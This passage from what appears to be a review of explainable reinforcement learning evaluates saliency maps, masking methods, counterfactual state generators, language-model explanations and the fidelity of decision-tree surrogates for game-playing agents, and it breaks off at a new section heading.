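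The ball may also be dark because the method blurs only the current frame, while this network has a memory of earlier ones. If the memory holds the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball for a single frame may change little, even in a network that tracks the ball closely. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues weakened the memory by 1% at each step. The Pong agent's outputs changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, when remembering the ball would be most useful. They caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

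The researchers had been unsure whether the Space Invaders agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired into dense groups. In the saliency videos, one alien turned blue, the agent shot at it, and the alien turned red as the reward approached. They took this as evidence of a sophisticated aiming strategy.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks from above. Greydanus and colleagues found that the far left of the wall suddenly became bright in the value map and stayed bright for about 70 frames, which they described as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". They had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game.

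They also used the maps to investigate agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were bright along the corridors and dark on the ghosts, which the agents failed to avoid. This suggested a fault that the researchers could confirm by checking the reward, which included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### The hint-pixel test

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained agents to play well for the wrong reasons, to test whether saliency maps could expose them. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained one group of agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. They trained a control group the same way, but with random hint pixels.

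All the agents scored at least as high as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright for the first group. In a small survey, more students could tell which of two agents had the sounder strategy when they had the maps.

This is good evidence that the method can find a region that matters, but the case was easy. The hint pixels contained the entire answer in one fixed place, away from everything else on the screen, and the researchers had put them there themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this planted feature is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. The test also covers only where the important information is, not whether a bright patch reveals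 a strategy, as the interpretations of Pong and Space Invaders assume.

### Testing the claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such inferences. Starting from 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence, and none of those was among the eight from Greydanus and colleagues.

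Two of the three came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims in the collection would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation could disprove that.

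Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in three parts: which objects are bright, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. For tunnelling, the claim would be that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to send the ball there. A claim in this form makes predictions about situations nobody has looked at yet.

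They tested three claims using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. The altered screens are still normal pictures of the game, whereas blurring produces pictures that the game could never generate, and the network may respond oddly to them.

Researchers moved the bricks sideways in Breakout to test whether the network had learned to recognise tunnels or only to respond to one part of the screen. If it recognises tunnels, the bright area of the saliency map should move with the tunnel. If it only responds to that part of the screen, the brightness should depend on where the tunnel is. Ordinary play can't distinguish these possibilities because the tunnel and its location always appear together.

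The brightness weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. Even a mirror image of the scene, with the ball, paddle and bricks in the same relation to one another, produced a different map.

These results are evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. They don't settle whether it aims at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the tunnel was in the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball, and they used a different agent from the one Greydanus and colleagues studied.

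The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it every few steps with a random number, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They ran 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each condition.

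Changing the score changed the agent's reward in every condition, typically because the agent died early, and some changes lowered the reward more than others. Yet the score's brightness on the saliency map hardly differed from normal in any condition. For object maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

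The third test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to look out for nearby danger. In 1,000 frames of object maps, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. They then moved the bright enemies closer or further away, with almost no effect.

In the blur maps, closer enemies tended to be slightly brighter during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Distance was probably correlated with something else in the game that affected the outputs, so an observer could have seen a real pattern in the maps and drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

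Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behavior rather than explaining it. In practice, a researcher would use a map to come up with a claim and then test the claim by changing the game.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Huber and colleagues tested the scores without relying on an observer to interpret them. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, then used 1,000 states from each game to compare five methods that alter the input.

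The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. This erases what the agent learned in those layers, so a map that reflects this learning should look very different. If the map stays the same, it must reflect something else, such as the edges in the picture.

Most of the methods passed. The clearest exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious weakness because the output layer turns the network's internal features into a choice of action. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of the changes in every action's output, made the maps depend much more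 on the learned weights.

The sum over all actions is the same feature that gave (4, 3) such a high score in the two-action example. A random output layer still turns a large change in the network's internal features into a large change in its outputs, taken together. Adding up all the changes therefore highlights much the same places, whatever the outputs mean. (Greydanus and colleagues designed the formula for networks that output action preferences, while a DQN outputs Q-values, so the weakness may not be equally large for their own agents.)

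The second test measures whether the bright pixels affect the decision. It starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, brightest first. After each step, the researchers run the network on the resulting screen and record its output for the action it chose on the full screen. If the map is accurate, the output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

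They used two kinds of cover, black and random pixels, and measured two outputs. One was the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the state is. The other was the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value. The table shows the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man. "Blur" is the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and RISE is a method that covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results:

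| Output and cover | Black squares | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

No method was best throughout. When the cover was black, the black-squares method did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. When the cover was random pixels, both did worse than a map of random scores. Results also varied a lot between states, and the ranking differed between games. In Breakout, versions of LIME, the local linear model described earlier, did best on most measures.

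Much of the difference came from whether the test used the same cover as the map. When Huber and colleagues made the square-patch maps with grey instead of black, the Ms. Pac-Man result for the Q-value with a random-pixel cover rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while the result with a black cover fell to about the level of a random map. So a map made with black squares mainly shows how the network reacts to black squares. Blurring had the same problem, although Huber and colleagues had expected it to be less sensitive to the choice of cover.

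The split between the two outputs also matters for reading a map. In the maps Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the game score, while the other methods regularly did. A high score may be a sign that the game is going well without favouring any particular move. Someone who sees the score highlighted and concludes that the agent uses it to choose moves may be confusing a sign of how well the game is going with a reason for choosing a move.

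### How attention changes during training

Most work so far examines a few frames from a fully trained agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead followed agents through training and measured saliency rather than judging it by eye. They labelled the pixels that belong to each object, added up the saliency within each object, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs. Because the inputs stayed the same, any change over time came from the network. Their main saliency method passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the units that contributed to it. They repeated the main comparisons with other saliency methods.

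Beylier and colleagues compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. Early in training, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved, the share of saliency on the bricks and the on-screen score fell for all of them, and the share on the ball and paddle rose. By the end, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training.

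They then changed the colour of the bricks to test whether the difference affected how the agents played. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which covers a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. That some agents rely on the appearance of the bricks is one of the best-supported findings from saliency maps, partly because the claim is modest. It doesn't cover how the agents use that information.

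Another experiment added a second ball to Pong. In one version, the second ball earned no reward, but trained agents' saliency maps still showed some saliency on it. Beylier and colleagues ran 100 trials in which each agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents usually went for the ball with the higher saliency, but those trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes chased it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

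The evidence from a third experiment is weaker. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a display, and the agent's saliency was mostly on its sense of joint positions and forces, not on its vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. They trained other agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres, and those agents had more saliency on the buttons. This shows that agents use vision more when the task requires it. Moving the buttons for the original agent and checking whether it missed would have tested for memorisation more directly.

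The method also requires someone to choose the objects beforehand. Saliency on the ball and on the paddle is easy to add up, but the distance between them isn't an object, so it gets no score even if the network's choice depends on it.

According to Saulières, Guo and colleagues found in 2021 that agents' saliency maps became more like human gaze as training progressed. These results are compatible with that finding, because early training moved saliency towards the ball and paddle, which human players also need to watch. But the QR-DQN and PPO agents earned similar scores in Breakout with very different maps, so similarity to human gaze can't be a general measure of how well an agent has learned.

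### How far the central criticism applies

The central criticism of surrogates doesn't apply to the scores in most saliency maps, because they come from the acting policy itself. If a blur changes the outputs from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5), the score measures that change in the acting policy's own outputs.

Some maps do come from a second model. LIME is one example, and Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, present another, called VisionMask. It is a separate neural network that looks at the screen and produces a map for each possible action. During training, the acting network stays fixed and responds to masked versions of the screen. If it can see only the bright area, it should choose the same action as before. If it can see only the rest, it should have no preference, and the bright area should be small. (Other researchers train masks over time steps instead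 of pixels, to find the moments that decide an episode.)

In Super Mario Bros., the acting network chose its original action on 95.9% of test screens when it was given only the area that VisionMask highlighted. With the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, the figure was 16.9%. The comparison favours VisionMask, which is trained to produce this result, while the older method was not designed for it. The result also shows that the highlighted area is enough to produce the action when plain background covers everything else, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on that area when it receives the full screen. Zuo and colleagues can, however, check individual maps against the acting network. In one frame, the map highlighted a dangerous plant, and removing the plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right.

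Even when the scores come straight from the acting network, they depend on the researcher's choices, including the type of cover and which outputs to measure. Researchers also have no independent record of how a network reaches its decisions to check a map against. Maier and colleagues propose testing saliency methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that exactly reproduces the original's memory and screen in 64 games and lets researchers calculate gradients. A researcher can then compare a map with the true path from, for example, the joystick to a pixel. This test could reveal methods that fail on a complex system, but a method that passes could still fail on a trained network, because the console only runs games and has not learned to play them.

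The larger gap is between the scores and how people interpret them. An observer who says "the agent aims at tunnels" is combining the map's bright areas with the agent's behaviour and a human understanding of the game, because no map shows this by itself. Different observers can give different accounts, and the same observers can explain similar maps differently. Nikulin and colleagues took one Breakout agent's map as a sign that the agent saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. For another agent with a similar map, they speculated that it had no concept of a tunnel and just aimed wherever it had already hit.

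An account like this is a simplified model of the policy. It makes predictions about screens the observer has never seen, so it can be wrong about the policy, just as a decision tree can. A tree makes a definite prediction for every state, so a researcher can count how often it agrees with the network. But most of the accounts that Atrey and colleagues collected are too vague to check this way, and 43 of the 46 were presented without further tests.

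## Can a second model find decisive moments, generate counterfactual states or explain in words?

A saliency map covers a single decision, so it can't show which moments of a game decided the result. It also doesn't show what would have made the agent act differently, and someone still has to explain it in words. Researchers have trained separate explanatory models for each task, and each kind tends to make errors that follow from what it learned to do.

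### Predicting the result from the whole episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict an agent's final reward from a record of the whole episode. The model needs the states, actions and rewards, but no access to the acting policy's network. It has three parts:

1. A recurrent network turns the state and action at each step into a list of numbers, and produces another list for the episode as a whole.
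2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, turns these lists into one number f for each step. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes.
3. A linear formula predicts the final reward y from those numbers:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weights are the explanation, so if w₄₀ is large, the 40th step contributes heavily to the prediction. The weights are the same for every episode, which suits games that start much the same way each time. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues also include the steps that correlate strongly with the heavily weighted ones.

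In Pong, EDGE highlighted the steps at which the agent hit the ball in a round it won, and the last few steps, when the ball was going past the paddle, in a round it lost. Those last steps make the loss easy to predict, but the agent may no longer have been able to prevent it. The mistake could have come earlier, when the paddle moved the wrong way. A model that learns to predict the result will highlight steps that reveal it, whether or not the agent's actions at those steps affected it.

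Guo and colleagues describe EDGE as approximating the agent's decision-making. But it is trained to predict the reward, so it could predict every result correctly without representing how the agent chooses a move.

### Testing the marked steps

Nobody can delete a step from a game, so Guo and colleagues replace the agent's actions instead. They take the most important steps in a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the game up to that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and then let the acting policy finish the game. If the steps were decisive, the final reward should change a lot. The score is

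log(length of the run ÷ length of the episode) − log(change in reward ÷ largest possible change),

and lower is better. If randomising 10 steps out of 200 turns a win into a loss, the score is log 0.05 − log 1, or about −3.0. If it takes 40 steps, the score is −1.6. The test ignores important steps outside the longest run, and Guo and colleagues say it could be improved by including several runs.

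They also checked whether the marked steps mattered in new games. From 2,000 games the agent had won, they picked the 30 steps most often marked as important, then made the agent act at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 30.3 for the best alternative method. In two contests between simulated robots, EDGE's lead over the best alternative was only one or two points. The published comparison doesn't include a test with 30 randomly chosen steps, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall in those two contests came from choosing the right steps.

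### Learning when the agent's action doesn't matter

A team that included three of EDGE's four authors later took a more direct approach. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, trained a second network, the mask, to interfere with the agent while it plays. At each step, the mask either lets the acting policy's action through or replaces it with a random one. The acting policy itself stays fixed. Training aims to minimise

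|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected return. The steps at which the mask leaves the agent alone are the important ones. In Pong, the agent can move at random for a while after returning the ball, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle.

A mask that never interferes leaves the return unchanged, so it would satisfy this objective perfectly without explaining anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a bonus for interfering more often. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average and by at most 14.98%. But they list a bonus weight of zero for five of the ten games, including the cart-pole, where the return didn't change at all. A preserved return is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how often the mask interfered.

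Better evidence comes from randomising the actions that the mask would have protected. Cheng and colleagues did this for 10% of the steps in each game and compared StateMask with EDGE and two methods that use the agent's own value estimates. One of these marks the states with the highest value. The other, LazyMDP, marks the states where the best action's Q-value is furthest above the average. The table shows how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points:

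| Game | Highest value | LazyMDP | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (robot contest) | 14.8 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | 18.6 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask had the largest effect in every game, although its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II was small compared with the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute EDGE's failure in complex games to the limits of its prediction model, which performs poorly on long episodes.

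The exact figures depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, randomising the steps EDGE marked made the agent lose 35.1 points in the original EDGE experiments but only 2.6 here. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the masking idea to groups of agents, even ranks EDGE above StateMask. In its test on Pong and a driving task, randomising the marked steps reduced the reward by 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. StateMask also has an advantage in all tests of this kind, because it learned from the effects of random actions, which are what the tests measure.

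Masking typically fails when opposite effects cancel out. Suppose acting at random at one step would lower the expected return by 0.3, while doing so at another would raise it by 0.3 because the agent's usual move there is a blunder. A mask that randomises both leaves the expected return unchanged, so neither step looks important, and someone trying to find out why the agent loses would miss the blunder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the need for a simulator wherever random actions would be dangerous. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) adds that masking relies on a policy that is already fairly good, which makes it less useful for an agent that is still learning.

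Even a correct mask identifies only the moments when the agent's choice mattered. To learn what the choice depended on, one needs to know what would have changed it.

### Generating a state in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual state is a slightly altered version of the current state in which the agent would choose another action. For example, a Ms. Pac-Man agent might take a detour to reach a pill either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it has failed to find the short route. If it takes the short route when the ghost is removed and the rest of the screen stays the same, the ghost is probably the reason for the detour.

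In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained neural networks to draw counterfactual screens for Atari games. An encoder compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and a generator rebuilds the frame from those numbers plus the acting policy's action probabilities. A third network learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The generator then has to get everything related to the action from the probabilities, so changing them should change the relevant parts of the picture.

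Setting the new action's probability to 1 could produce an unrealistic picture. Olson and colleagues instead use a compressed version of the acting network's internal state, z, and look for a nearby point z* that makes the new action a′ more likely. They minimise

‖z* − z‖² + log(1 − π(z*, a′)),

where the first term keeps the change small and π(z*, a′) is the probability of the new action. The generator draws the final frame using the action probabilities at z*.

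One user study tested generated counterfactual frames with two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos of both agents, 17 of 30 people identified the faulty one. After seeing the generated frames, 27 of 30 did, and 60% also worked out what was wrong with it. The main clue was that the faulty agent's ship never moved in those frames.

This training doesn't check whether the agent would take the new action on the finished frame. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran that check in *GANterfactual-RL* by giving the frames to the agents. Across three Ms. Pac-Man agents and the same two Space Invaders agents, the agents took the intended action on only 17% to 28% of the frames from Olson and colleagues' method. An agent choosing at random among its five or six actions would match the intended one 17% to 20% of the time.

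People therefore found the faulty agent with the help of pictures that were unreliable as individual "why not" answers, since most were wrong about what the agent would do. Huber and colleagues' explanation is that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, and that this was enough to reveal an object the agent couldn't see.

Huber and colleagues' method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a generator to alter frames from one group so that they look like frames from another. A second network learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The generator must produce frames that this network classifies as real and assigns to the new action. It must also be able to recover the original frame from the altered one. When given the altered frames, the agent chose the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases.

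That is much better, but between three and five of every ten frames are still wrong. One likely reason is that the generator learns to change a surrogate network's prediction of the agent's action, and the acting policy may respond differently. The test may also have caused some of the errors. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which show motion, but the test gave them the same generated frame four times.

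In a study of three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different aims, people identified an average of 1.65 of the aims with these counterfactual frames, 1.18 with frames from the older method and 0.8 with no counterfactuals. The frames did not make people better at choosing the right agent for a given goal.

### Could the generated states occur?

A generated frame can lead the agent to take the intended action and still be impossible in the game. For the submarine game Seaquest, Olson and colleagues' generator once drew two submarines, although no training frame contained more than one. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanish because they make up so few pixels that leaving one out barely affects the training loss. Survey participants rated the realism of the generated frames at 4.00 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for real frames.

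Olson and colleagues also tried showing people only real frames, which avoids impossible pictures. They searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. Often even that frame differed in many objects at once, so people couldn't tell which ones mattered. With these frames, the number of people who identified the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14 out of 30.

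It is easier to check whether a state is possible when it consists of numbers with known limits. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) adapted Huber and colleagues' generator to a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where an agent moves bikes between five stations. Only 82% of the generated states stayed within three basic limits, such as the number of bikes a station can hold. On average, the generated states also differed from the originals in nearly 69% of their 38 features, which makes it hard to pick out a reason for the agent's decision.

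All the states found by searching through the simulator respected the limits, because the simulator can't produce states that violate them. The search took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while the generator took less than a millisecond after more than half a day of training. However, a state can satisfy all three limits and still never arise in practice.

As with a blurred patch in a saliency map, the network's response to an impossible state may reveal little about how it behaves in states that occur.

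### Rationales learned from human commentary

Most people would prefer an explanation in words to a picture or a list of time steps. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. They then trained a neural network, of the kind used for machine translation, to turn a game state and an action into a remark like one a player would make. They say this explains behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". People found these rationales more satisfying than other kinds of explanation.

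The network is trained on what people said, so it learns people's reasons for a move. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) uses the same approach with a Frogger agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value in a table. A rationale such as "I'm going now because there's a gap in the traffic" may describe the situation correctly, but the network wrote it without access to the table. Its input is the game state, the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left. As with an action influence model, an agent that jumped at random in the same state would get the same explanation.

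A rationale is plausible if it would be a good reason for the action, but it is true only if the action depended on it. A fluent writer who knows the game can give a good reason for almost any sensible move without knowing anything about the agent.

### Language models as narrators

The problem is more serious with large language models because they are much more fluent and know a great deal about games. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) was an early study of whether these models can understand an agent from a record of its behaviour. If a model receives only a state and an action, its input doesn't contain the reason for the action, so even a more capable model can only make a better-informed guess.

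Asking a model to explain an action also invites it to produce a justification. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) points out that the request presupposes that there is something to explain. The paper looks for conditions under which an explanation can score well on every measure of quality and still be wrong about the agent.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give the language model information about the policy as well. They use DAgger to copy the policy into a decision tree, follow the current state's path through the tree, and put the questions along that path into the prompt. For example, in a search-and-rescue game, an engineer moves east past some rubble. If the path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the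 engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

To measure accuracy, they used hand-written policies whose real aims they knew. One policy gave priority to rescuing victims and the other to searching rooms. An expert checked 20 explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, for each type of situation. The table shows how often the explanation identified the policy's overall strategy and its immediate goal. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations from a sample of the agent's recorded moves, and with no information about the policy beyond the current state and action:

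| Policy and type of goal | Strategy, with tree path | Goal, with tree path | Goal, with recorded moves | Goal, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 70% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Search, long-term | 90% | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Search, short-term | 100% | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

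When the goal was short-term, GPT-4 identified it at least 90% of the time without any information about the policy. The situation made the goal obvious, so a correct answer is no evidence that the explanation drew on the policy. Ambiguous situations are a better test because the same move fits more than one goal. There, GPT-4 never identified the searching policy's goal without the tree path, but did in 35% of cases with it. Most of the explanations given with the path still described the overall strategy correctly but named the wrong goal. Such a mixture of correct and incorrect claims is hard to detect, and Zhang and colleagues found that people without expertise struggled to spot invented facts.

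A correct explanation also didn't guarantee a correct prediction. For the rescue policy's short-term goals, all the explanations based on tree paths were right, but GPT-4, given the same kind of information, correctly predicted the agent's next action only 40% of the time.

These tests cover only part of the possible error. A simple hand-written policy is probably easier to copy into a tree than a neural network is. With a neural network, the tree could disagree with the acting policy, and the language model could then misdescribe the tree.

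Asking the acting policy for its own reasons doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where the policy is itself a language model, reinforcement learning raised the share of stated reasons that matched the correct category from 38% to as much as 47%. The paper cautions that this doesn't show the reasons reflect the model's internal reasoning.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead tests a language model's claims against the acting policy's behavior. The agent plays Crafter, a survival game about gathering materials and making tools. An evaluating language model turns each explanation into five predictions. Each prediction specifies a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. For example, if the explanation says the agent is heading for a tree because it has no wood, one can give it wood and see whether it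 still heads for the tree.

Atrey and colleagues ran this kind of test on saliency maps. How convincing the explanation sounds doesn't affect the result, but the evaluating model's choice of predictions does. A prediction that any competent player would fulfil, such as fleeing from a monster when low on health, can come true even if the explanation is wrong about this agent.

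## How closely does the explanatory model match the agent?

Researchers usually report a surrogate's fidelity as a single number. On a set of test states D,

fidelity = (number of states in D where π̂(s) = π(s)) ÷ (number of states in D)

Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the agent. A tree that picks the network's action in 950 of 1,000 states has a fidelity of 95%. Qian and colleagues use this definition in *ReShap*, and it works well when there are only a few possible actions. Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, rarely match exactly, so researchers measure how far apart the two outputs are.

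Cheng and colleagues' survey uses "fidelity" in a second sense, for tests like those of EDGE and StateMask, which disturb whatever an explanation marks as critical. The resulting score shows whether the explanation found something important, and it doesn't involve a second policy.

### One copy, several scores

A tree's fidelity to the network it copies, meaning the share of states in which the two agree, depends on which states are tested. Suppose the network balances the cart-pole, and the tree agrees with it in every state where the pole leans less than 2 degrees and in 60% of the states where it leans further. The network keeps the pole within 2 degrees 99% of the time, so fidelity on the network's own episodes is 99.6%. When the tree takes over, it balances less well, and the pole leans further than 2 degrees in 30% of states. Fidelity on those episodes is 88%. Someone who cares only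 about near-falls would test only the states beyond 2 degrees and get 60%.

Bewley distinguishes these three versions of fidelity and argues that the right one depends on what people want to know about the network. The obvious default is to use the states that the network itself reaches. DAgger and VIPER instead train on states that the copy reaches, which suits a copy that will take control. Bewley doubts conclusions about the network drawn from a tree trained this way, because the network may rarely reach those states.

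Fidelity can also change with conditions. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises an agent as a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action. For one agent, the graph's action fidelity fell from 63.4% in normal conditions to 42.8% under an adversarial attack, which is interference meant to make the agent fail.

A test set can be too easy as well. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another version of their work on soft trees, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) copied networks that drive a simulated racing car and tested the copies on a random tenth of the recorded frames. On each single track, trees of depth 16 or more agreed with the network almost perfectly. But the car started every episode at rest from the same point, and ten episodes on each of the three tracks gave 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames.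 All three totals divide evenly by ten, as they would if the network drove the same lap ten times. If it did, nearly every test frame also appeared in the training data, and the test mostly measured how well the trees had memorized that data.

### Equal returns, different behaviour

Similarity of return is the gap between the copy's return and the network's. Bewley measures fidelity separately from both this gap and the return itself, because a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, in the continuous version of Mountain Car, Ringer and Tokic report an average return of 94 for both the network and its tree, with the same spread. The tree could still be getting up the hill with a different series of pushes.

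*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that behaved differently from the network it copied, although both had perfect scores. The tree kept a pole balanced for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but it switched rapidly between extremes of force, while the network varied its force smoothly. An engineer who used the tree to estimate how much the network would wear a real motor would be badly wrong.

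Dahlin and colleagues tried a stricter version of similarity of return. They started the copy and the network from the same state, compared their returns, and repeated this over a grid of starting states. In Mountain Car, this measure barely changed with the size of the tree, and the share of matching actions better indicated how well a tree performed.

Bewley's strictest measure compares how often each policy takes each action in each state. If these frequencies match exactly, the two policies make the same choices in every state they visit and earn the same return. But a small tree rarely matches exactly, and Bewley warns that a closer but still inexact match may not improve either fidelity or return.

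Bewley argues that an explanatory model is for analysis and should never be run as a controller. That seems a little too strict, because a clear gap in return between the copy and the network, as with the Mario trees, shows that they differ somewhere. Equal returns, however, don't show that they make the same choices.

### Zhou's dilemma

The conflict between copying a model and performing well is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers extracted readable rules from neural networks that sorted examples into classes. They judged the rules on fidelity to the network, accuracy on new examples, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that the first two can be incompatible. For an example x, let R(x) be the rules' answer, N(x) the network's answer and h(x) the correct one. Then

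fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

When the network is wrong, the rules can't both match it and be right. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 examples. Rules with perfect fidelity would also be right on 90, and getting all 100 right would lower their fidelity to 90%.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on the examples the network gets wrong. On the other 90, correcting the rules raises both scores, so both can rise for a long time while the rules are still poor. The conflict matters most when the rules already copy an imperfect network well.

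Zhou proposed deciding first what the rules are for. Accuracy should not count if the aim is to understand the network, and fidelity should not count if the aim is an accurate and readable system, because the network is then just a tool for finding one. Zhou considered finding such a system the main aim and understanding the network a secondary one, which is the reverse of the priorities in explaining an agent.

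Bewley extends the argument to agents. Nobody has a list of correct actions for an agent, so return takes the place of accuracy. People who want to replace the network should optimise the copy for return, and can discard the network once the copy performs well enough, while those who want to explain the network should optimise for fidelity. Bewley sees no coherent position in between, and criticises several studies for training a copy on one measure and judging it by another, as with the Mario trees.

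Another of Bewley's examples is a 2019 study by Nageshrao and colleagues, who copied a controller that makes a car follow the one ahead. They compared the copy with the original by plotting both sets of actions over time. But once the two have made different choices, they are in different situations. At the tenth second, one car may be following more closely than the other, so comparing their actions at that moment doesn't show whether the controllers would act alike in the same situation.

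### When the copy beats the agent

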